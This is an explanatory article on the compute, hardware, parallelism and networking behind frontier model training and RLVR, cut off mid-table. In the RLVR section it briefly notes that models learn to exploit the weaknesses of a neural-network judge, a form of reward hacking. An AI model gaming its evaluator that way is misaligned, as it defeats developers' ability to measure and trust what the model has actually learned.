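# Infrastructure requirements and compute scale for frontier AI training

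## What does it take to train a frontier model, and how large has the hardware become?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers through repeated calculations on examples. Each calculation is simple, mostly multiplication or addition, but one large model needs so many that a single top-end chip from 2022 would take about a thousand years to do them. Developers therefore split the work over thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months. The chips need buildings, cooling and electricity, and the largest site at the end of 2026 has a capacity of more than a gigawatt for its computers alone.

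### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more about its training than most of its rivals. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies these by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, in layer after layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the V4 models, has 61 layers. The final output is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

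Training proceeds in steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the network receives a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software compares the predictions with the actual tokens to calculate the loss, a measure of the error. In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss through the layers and calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These results together are the gradient. The update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the next step starts from the new weights.

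DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens. That is about 350,000 steps, or somewhat more, since the early batches were smaller. In the standard method, each step must finish before the next begins, so extra chips can shorten a step but cannot run several steps at once.

In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. DeepSeek's text included web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant. All later training is called post-training. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code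 that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks (long jobs that involve tools), then trained a single model to match them all, a technique called distillation.

Many recent models, including V4-Pro, are mixtures of experts, in which a small router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but only about 49 billion are active for any one token, because in each layer a token passes through just 6 of 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share.

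### Chips, nodes and clusters

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, processors that carry out many multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, but Google has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and training, gives a release price of $34,000 for the Nvidia H100, the flagship of 2022, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single AI chip at full load. A node is one server, usually with several accelerators and some ordinary processors. A cluster is many nodes connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building or buildings that house one or more clusters, and its owner may rent parts of it to different customers.

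Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that a training run performs. FLOP/s measures speed in FLOP per second. Every accelerator has a peak speed, which its maker specifies for ideal conditions. This peak depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and at half that, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴, with 16-bit numbers.

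No training run reaches its chips' peak computing rate, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips and repairs elsewhere in the cluster. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU, or simply utilisation) is the share of that peak rate that goes into the model's own calculations.

Companies buy different chips, so a plain chip count is a poor guide to capacity, and analysts convert it into H100-equivalents. In a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis of the largest sites, Ben Cottier adds up the peak 8-bit rates of all the chips at a site and divides the sum by the peak 8-bit rate of one H100. According to filings cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, held at least 440,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in mid-2026. Epoch counts these as 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. The unit compares only peak arithmetic,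 so two sites with the same figure can still differ in memory, networking and the training they deliver.

### How much arithmetic one model needs

For pre-training there is a simple rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The six is the number of FLOP per active weight per token. In the forward pass, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 because it needs two calculations of the same size, one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and one to compute the weight's gradient. The weight update adds negligible compute because it happens only once per batch, and a batch contains tens of millions of tokens.

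With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That formula uses only the active parameters. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure 33 times too high.

If the developer uses H100s with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, each chip contributes 0.3 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, useful FLOP/s. Dividing the total FLOP by that rate gives 3.3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 9 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips, the run takes 38 days, and each step with a full-sized batch takes a little over nine seconds.

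The hardware in this example is illustrative, not DeepSeek's own cluster, and the training time depends on the assumptions. The same 10,000 chips would take 28 days at 40% utilisation and 57 days at 20%. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would double the peak throughput and halve the time if utilisation stayed the same, which it may well not. At the H100's release price, the chips alone would cost $340 million, and at 1,000 watts each they would draw about 10 megawatts.

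The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is also closer to a minimum than an exact count of the operations the chips performed. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which requires more computation as the text gets longer. DeepSeek began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, although the V4 design limits the extra computation. The rule also leaves out work that a developer has to repeat. DeepSeek reports sudden spikes in the loss during training, which it handled by returning to a slightly earlier point and continuing temporarily in a more stable mode. That mode took about 20% more time while active, but the company considers the added overhead negligible across the whole run. The rule doesn't count post-training, or the experiments and abandoned models that precede a final training run.

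### The largest sites at the end of 2026

Ten thousand H100s would be a small installation by current standards. The table lists the five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's late-November 2026 ranking. IT power is the electrical capacity available to chips, servers and network equipment, excluding cooling. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
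|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |

Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has recently come to lead on both measures. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed New Carlisle first by power with the same 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. The two rankings still differ further down. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity because of its chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) identifies them as Amazon's Trainium2, which perform fewer operations per watt than the newest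 Nvidia products. An estimate of a site's computing capacity based on its power can therefore be off by a third or more.

These numbers are estimates rather than meter readings. Epoch's researchers infer most of them from permits, company statements and satellite images, in which the cooling equipment shows how much heat a building can shed. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the computing capacity of record-setting sites, the factor is 1.3. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta differ by only a thousand H100-equivalents, so the estimates can't establish which is larger, but the lead of Colossus 2 over both is fairly safe. The figures for Colossus 2 are also better supported than most, because its owner disclosed chip counts and power for successive phases of the project when it filed for a stock-market listing.

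The same page on Colossus 2 shows how fast a site can grow. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. By that October the first 110,000 chips were running, and by June 2026 the site had quadrupled, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all run work there.

According to Epoch, average power use at these data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the IT power. The 99 sites that Epoch covers have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Most of the large sites are in the United States. In a November 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), Cottier estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity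 of Colossus 2.

### How fast the records rise

Since August 2024, when the first Colossus opened, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The estimate rests on about ten record-setting events, and when Cottier varied their dates and sizes at random within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Growth since the analysis was published in June 2026 has matched the estimate. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and 27 months later Colossus 2 has almost fifteen times as many, which also works out to one doubling every seven months.

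Power has grown more slowly. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that it has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, with a plausible range of 8 to 13 months. Their estimate rests on only six record-setting increases, and in two of these New Carlisle broke its own record. From the first of the six (237 MW at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska) to the present 1,246 MW, the doubling time is nearer twelve months, which is still within their range.

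Computing capacity is growing faster than power use because chips are becoming more energy-efficient. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power use grows 2.3-fold, each watt must support about 1.4 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. This closely matches Epoch's overview of AI chips, which reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year.

Everything larger than the present Colossus 2 is a projection. Epoch expects that site itself to reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW in early 2027. Ranked by computing capacity, the next records on its list are

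- Google's Goodnight, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027;
- QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027;
- Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million in January 2028, a figure that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) repeated in November.

Ranked by power instead, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin comes first, with 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, ahead of New Carlisle with 1,925 MW and a Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 MW. Hyperion, at 1,632 MW, would have less power than New Carlisle but more than twice its computing capacity.

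Half a year later, the dates forecast in the June analysis have a mixed record. Stargate Abilene reached a million H100-equivalents at the start of November 2026, as forecast. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach a million in October but stands at 770,000. Cedar Rapids was due to have nearly a million by mid-November, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it does not appear among the top five. Such delays are normal in construction, and Epoch itself considers delay more likely than early completion.

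Growth in power capacity may be slowing. The three record-setting sites that Campos and Cottier expect in 2028 have only about half the capacity expected from the past trend. A line fitted to the projected sites alone doubles about every 20 months. Campos and Cottier call this weak evidence because there are only five projected sites, and developers may yet announce others or enlarge existing ones. Cottier expects growth in computing capacity to pause after Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027 and then return to the trend.

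### The largest known training run

Satellite images can show data center sites but not training runs, and most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. As of Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, the largest known training run was for its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about fifty times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

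Grok 4 has held the record for the largest known training run for a surprisingly long time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about when a run will pass 10²⁷ FLOP, already listed it as the largest model in September 2025. Yet the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four to six. The record may have stood for a year because developers stopped enlarging their runs, but more probably they stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them, so the figure for Grok 4 is best read as the largest that outsiders can estimate. Extrapolating from the models it can estimate, Epoch expects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

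On paper, the hardware for much larger runs exists. If all 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 worked on one model, at the 30% utilisation and 16-bit peak used in the earlier example, they would match Grok 4's training compute in about 13 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training would take a little over six hours. But three companies share the site, and Cottier points out that even a data centre whose servers are all on one network might not serve as one training cluster. The network between the chips determines whether a million of them can work on the same calculation without spending most of their time waiting for one another.

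## Why does pre-training need thousands of chips linked by a fast network?

A single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a frontier model. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that training even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, would take 288 years on one Nvidia V100. The run could not actually start, because the model would not fit in the chip's memory. Splitting the work over thousands of chips solves both problems, but the chips then have to exchange partial results throughout every training step. The speed of those exchanges limits how many chips can usefully work on one model.

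### Why the model does not fit on one chip

A weight takes up far more memory during training than in the finished model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the requirement for a common set-up, in which the chips calculate with 16-bit numbers and an optimiser called Adam works out the updates. Each weight needs

- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
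- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, which receives the updates;
- 4 bytes for a running average of its past gradients;
- 4 bytes for a running measure of how large those gradients have been, which Adam uses to scale the update.

That makes 16 bytes, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. For a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, the total is

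(1.6 × 10¹²) × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes,

which would fill the memory of 320 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek's own total will differ somewhat, since *DeepSeek-V4* describes training with another optimiser, Muon. The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but no memory here, because the next token may need different experts and the cluster has to hold them all.

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, offers a check on the first item in the list. It has 379 billion weights, and the download is 758 gigabytes, or 2 bytes per weight. Under the convention of 16 bytes per weight, training it would take about 6 terabytes of memory.

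The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass uses them. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the 16 bytes of state per weight at 24 gigabytes in total and the activations at about 60, with 32 sequences of a thousand tokens each. Discarding most activations and recalculating them when needed cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but requires a third more computation.

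Newer chips have more memory, but the example would still need more than one rack of them. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so a rack of 72 holds 20.7 of the 25.6 terabytes required. A model of this size therefore needs at least a hundred to several hundred chips to have enough memory. Finishing training within months takes tens of thousands.

### Three ways to divide the work

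**Data parallelism** splits each batch of text among copies of the model. If a cluster holds 20 complete copies, each one runs the forward and backward passes on a twentieth of the batch and computes a gradient. The copies then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so they stay identical. Each copy has to send data as large as its gradient, but only once per step, and it can start sending before the backward pass ends because the gradients of the last layers are finished first. If one copy is late, the others must wait for its gradient before they can update their weights and start the next step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others, and that it was hard to find because the fault often looked like slow communication.

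Storing the same 16 bytes in all 20 copies of the model wastes memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed a method, ZeRO, that divides them among the copies instead. Each copy stores the optimiser's numbers and gradients for only its own share of the weights, which adds no traffic. Dividing the weights as well saves more memory but raises the traffic by half, because the copies must then fetch weights from one another as they calculate.

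**Tensor parallelism** divides the arithmetic inside each layer, which consists mainly of multiplications by large grids of weights called matrices. Each chip holds some of a matrix's columns and calculates its part of the result. After a second multiplication, each chip has only a partial sum, and the group must add these together before the next part of the layer can begin. In the scheme that Narayanan and colleagues describe, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for every small portion of the batch. If a message is late, the whole group has to wait in the middle of a layer, often with little other work to do.

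**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following ones, and each passes its activations on when it finishes. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. To keep all these stages busy, the software cuts the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another, like cars on an assembly line. The last stage still has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first stage must wait at the end for gradients to come back. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, is

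**bubble ÷ useful time = (p − 1) ÷ m**

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the bubble is almost as long as the useful work. With 160 microbatches, it is 9% as long. Narayanan and colleagues shortened the bubble by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, which divides the bubble by the number of groups but multiplies the number of messages by the same factor. A more recent schedule fills the bubble with the part of the backward pass that no other stage depends on, but uses roughly twice the memory.

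A late message between two pipeline stages can cause delays well beyond those stages. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in a four-stage pipeline where the gradients for microbatch 1 come back late. The stage waiting for them cannot start microbatch 3 on time, and that delay later holds up microbatch 5.

Tensor parallelism also moves far more data than pipeline parallelism. The largest model that Narayanan and colleagues tested had a trillion weights in 128 layers, with each layer split over eight chips. By their formulas, each chip exchanges about 730 megabytes per layer for tensor parallelism when the model processes one sequence of 2,048 tokens. Passing the same sequence to the next pipeline stage takes about 105 megabytes, and only at the boundary between stages.

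Developers combine all three methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100s. It split each layer over 8 chips and the sequence of layers into 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and it ran 128 copies in parallel. By the 16-byte rule, each chip would have needed about 51 of its 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta also divided the gradients and the optimiser's numbers among the copies, which left more room for activations. For very long texts, it divided each sequence among chips too. If a model has experts, developers can spread them over different chips, which is called expert parallelism.

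Narayanan and colleagues showed how much the combination matters in a comparison on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They measured how fast a GPT-3-sized model trained with the batch fixed at 1,536 sequences, and projected how long training on 300 billion tokens would take.

| A100s | Data parallelism with ZeRO | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
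| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With data parallelism alone, the last 768 chips contributed nothing. Each chip processed less text but exchanged as much data as before, much of it over the slower links between servers. The comparison somewhat understates what ZeRO can do, because developers can combine it with the other methods, as Meta later did. But it shows that the same chips can do more than three times as much training if developers divide the work well.

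### Adding up the gradients

Averaging the gradients is an all-reduce, an operation in which every worker contributes a list of numbers and every worker receives the sum. Sending all the lists to one chip would overwhelm that chip's connection. A common alternative arranges the *n* workers in a ring and cuts each gradient into *n* pieces. In each round, every worker sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After *n* − 1 rounds, each worker holds one piece of the finished sum. Another *n* − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around until everyone has all of them. Each worker has then sent

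**2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × the size of the gradient**

Each worker sends 1.5 times the size of the gradient when there are four workers, and almost exactly twice its size when there are thousands. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that this is the minimum when workers pass partial sums to each other. It takes at least *n* − 1 messages before any worker can have the total, and *n* − 1 more to send it to the others. Switches that do the addition inside the network can cut the traffic by about half.

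As an example, take 10,000 H100s training a model the size of V4-Pro, with each copy spread over 500 chips, which makes 20 copies. The gradient has 1.6 trillion numbers of 2 bytes each, or 3.2 terabytes, so each chip is responsible for 6.4 gigabytes. It exchanges this with the 19 chips that hold the same part in the other copies:

2 × 19/20 × 6.4 GB ≈ 12.2 GB.

The network links in Meta's Llama 3 cluster run at 400 gigabits per second, so a chip can send 50 gigabytes per second and the exchange takes 0.24 seconds. The arithmetic for one step takes a little over nine seconds on this cluster, so the delay would be small even if none of the exchange overlapped with other work. Over a 10-gigabit link, the exchange would take nearly ten seconds, longer than the arithmetic.

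Real systems differ from the example. Meta added up Llama 3's gradients as 32-bit numbers, which doubles the traffic compared with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek sent its experts' gradients as 16-bit numbers but avoided the ring, because rounding at every stop would let small errors build up. Instead, each chip sent each piece of its gradients directly to the chip responsible for adding up that piece in 32-bit arithmetic.

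### A fast network inside the rack, a slower one outside

Tensor parallelism needs much faster links than the gradient exchange does. In the trillion-weight example, an H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would spend about 30 milliseconds computing its share of one layer for one sequence. Exchanging the 730 megabytes over a 400-gigabit link would take another 15 milliseconds, adding about 50% to the time. Over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between nearby chips, the exchange takes less than 2 milliseconds. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this effect in 2019 when they split the layers of a 40-billion-weight model across two servers and the chips reached less than 5% of their peak speed.

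Clusters therefore have two networks. The faster one joins the chips in a server or a rack, and the slower one joins the racks. The slower network uses InfiniBand or Ethernet with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write straight into the memory of a distant chip. The table compares three generations of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia lists speeds of 900, 1,800 and 3,600 gigabytes per second per chip for NVLink, the faster network. These figures count both directions, so the table shows half of each. The speeds for the slower network come from Meta for the H100, from StorageReview for Blackwell Ultra and from the technology supplier WWT for Rubin.

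| Generation | Chips joined by NVLink | NVLink, each way per chip | Network between racks, each way per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

Both speeds have doubled with each generation, so NVLink has stayed nine times as fast as the slower network. The larger change is that 72 chips can share NVLink instead of 8, which lets a developer split layers more finely, or keep more of a model's experts close together, without using the slower network. Google's TPUs have their own direct links, which join them in pods.

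Bandwidth also varies within the slower network. In the Llama 3 cluster, each rack held 16 chips, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 chips that could all send at full speed at once. Eight pods made up the full cluster of about 24,000 chips, but the switches connecting them had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every chip to send at full speed between pods. Meta's software therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, and put pipeline stages further apart and data-parallel copies furthest apart, because communication between the copies is least sensitive to delay.

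*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how, for Llama 4, Meta extended the design to more than 100,000 chips in several neighbouring buildings. The links between zones of a building, and between buildings, now carry 1/2.8 of full traffic, up from 1/7. But compared with a message between two chips in the same rack, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long, one to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long.

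Long delays waste bandwidth unless enough data is in transit at once. At 50 gigabytes per second and a delay of 30 microseconds, a sender must have 1.5 megabytes in transit to keep the line full. Nvidia's standard communication software cut messages into chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes and copied each one through a buffer on the chip, which also took processor time away from training. Meta's replacement sends data directly from one chip's working memory to another's. It limits the amount in transit according to distance, because sending everything at once congested the switches. With the new software, Llama 4's training steps took up to 12% less time, which on a cluster of 100,000 chips can be equivalent to adding about 13,000 more.

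### What stops a run from growing without limit

Suppose the developer in the earlier example buys more H100s and runs more copies, but keeps the batch at 94.4 million tokens.

| Chips | Copies | Sequences of 4,096 tokens per copy | Arithmetic per step | Gradient exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,150 | 9.4 s | 0.24 s |
| 100,000 | 200 | 115 | 0.94 s | 0.25 s |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.09 s | 0.26 s |

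Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic proportionally, but not the time spent on the exchange. At 100,000 chips, the software can still run most of the exchange during the backward pass. At a million, the exchange takes nearly three times as long as the arithmetic, so most of the new chips would be idle most of the time. There would also be too few sequences to fill a pipeline. The ring becomes a problem too, because with 2,000 copies it needs almost 4,000 consecutive rounds. For some of its exchanges, Meta uses methods that double the distance at each round and so need only a few dozen rounds.

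The developer could instead split each copy over more chips. This shrinks each chip's part of the gradient but increases tensor and pipeline traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that large clusters do best by extending all the methods together, though this only delays the problem. Meta measured a slowdown on a smaller scale when it trained Llama 3. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the batch unchanged cut the speed per chip from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast.

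#### The critical batch size

A larger batch would give every chip more to do between exchanges, and up to a point this works well. The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all text. A larger batch makes that estimate more accurate, so the model can learn as much in fewer, larger steps. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more text to the same step helps little. The critical batch size is the batch size at which this begins to happen.

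An equation from 2018, by Sam McCandlish and colleagues, describes the trade-off for reaching a given loss:

**(steps ÷ minimum steps − 1) × (tokens ÷ minimum tokens − 1) = 1**

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch ten times larger, it needs 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens. Ten times as many chips would then finish the run in 55% of the time, but would do 5.5 times as much arithmetic.

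The equation is only a rough guide. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that it implies the smallest possible batch is always best for a given amount of text, whereas in experiments with the usual optimiser the best batch grows with the amount of text. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly. They took two models, of 1 and 7 billion weights, saved at various points in training, and trained each saved version for 2 billion more tokens with different batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens, with similar curves for both models. Training the smaller model with a batch that grew in the same way gave a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

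The implications for the largest runs are less certain, because the experiments are so much smaller. For V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 30 million tokens, and other published formulas that he compares give 19 to 172 million. A formula for the critical batch size in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives 52 million, but that paper applied it to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, about a two-hundredth of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek chose 94.4 million, which is within the 19 to 172 million range.

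Under most of these formulas, the batch should grow more slowly than the amount of text. If a developer trains on ten times as many tokens, Schaipp's law and the critical-size formula allow a batch three to four times larger, so the run needs about three times as many steps. To finish in the same number of months, each step has to be about three times faster.

#### The shortest possible step

Adding chips can shorten a training step only so far, because each layer needs the result of the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication, with the communication it requires, takes at least 9 microseconds on hardware of the A100 and H100 generations, however many chips share the work. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 of these in sequence, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit at most about 2.2 billion steps. With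 4 million tokens per batch and the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Chips would be used less efficiently long before that. In their simulation of H100 clusters, limited bandwidth makes utilisation start to fall noticeably for training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, or a little over two years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. Beyond this point, adding chips still speeds up the run, but by less and less. Once delays limit the run's speed, adding chips does not help at all.

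These limits are not firm. They depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and a batch of 4 million tokens is now small. With V4-Pro's batch size and 61 layers, the same formula would put both limits roughly 45 times higher, even after a correction for the use of experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a more optimistic rule for the batch size moved the point of falling utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Chip failures, which their simulation leaves out, would lower the limits. They expect better hardware alone to raise the limits by at most a factor of a hundred. Money may well run out first, since they calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

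### One cluster of 100,000 chips or ten of 10,000

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can train a single model much sooner than any one of ten separate groups of 10,000, although the ten groups together have the same peak speed. At 30% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take the large cluster 195 days, or somewhat more once communication slows it down, while one of the smaller groups would need more than five years. Each smaller group would have enough memory to train a model like V4-Pro, since 10,000 H100s hold 800 terabytes, about thirty times that model's training state. The ten groups could finish ten models the size of Grok 4 in those five years or more, but the models would be long out of date by then.

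The groups cannot avoid exchanging gradients by each training on a tenth of the text and combining the results at the end. Every step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced. Without the exchange, the groups' weights diverge, and each group ends up with a model that has had a tenth of the training. Exchanging updates less often is a possible compromise, mostly of interest for training across distant sites.

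Separate groups of chips work just as well when the work consists of many independent jobs. The experiments behind one of the batch-size formulas took nearly a million chip-hours, according to Schaipp, but they were spread over many small training runs, which ten unconnected clusters could have shared. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions of its largest model separately, starting from the same weights, and merged them in a few minutes while keeping most of what each had gained. Answering users' questions also divides easily, because each copy of the model can work alone, as does much of reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model attempt different tasks at the same time.

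## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards use compute differently?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model must first generate the text it learns from by attempting tasks that a program can check, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, but it uses chips so inefficiently that generation usually takes most of the chip time. Chips that are poor value for pre-training can therefore be worth buying for RLVR.

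### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the numbers for a large run. DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. Each round went as follows:

1. The software drew 512 questions from a collection of problems in mathematics, coding and logic.
2. The model attempted each question 16 times. Each attempt, or rollout, could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the 16 rollouts differ.
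3. A program checked all 8,192 rollouts. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for coding problems it ran the code against a set of tests.
4. The software calculated an advantage for each rollout, a number that shows how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same question.
5. The software split the rollouts at random into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once per batch.
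6. The new weights replaced the old ones in the system that generates text, and the next round began.

The whole run made 10,400 updates, which works out to 650 rounds and 5.3 million rollouts. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In pre-training, the model learns from its prediction error on every token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a rollout of perhaps 30,000 tokens gets a single score, plus a check that it follows the required format. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning in more detail for these tasks, because models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such a judge and retraining it takes more compute.

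### How a score changes the weights

R1-Zero's training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024). It compares each rollout with the others in its group, meaning the other attempts at the same question:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

The update makes every token in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The method also limits each change. At the usual setting, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it.

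An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should do. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves the memory that network would need. Most openly published systems use some form of GRPO. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the leading companies to keep using their own versions of PPO because they are less constrained by compute.

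The table applies the formula to a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Rollouts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
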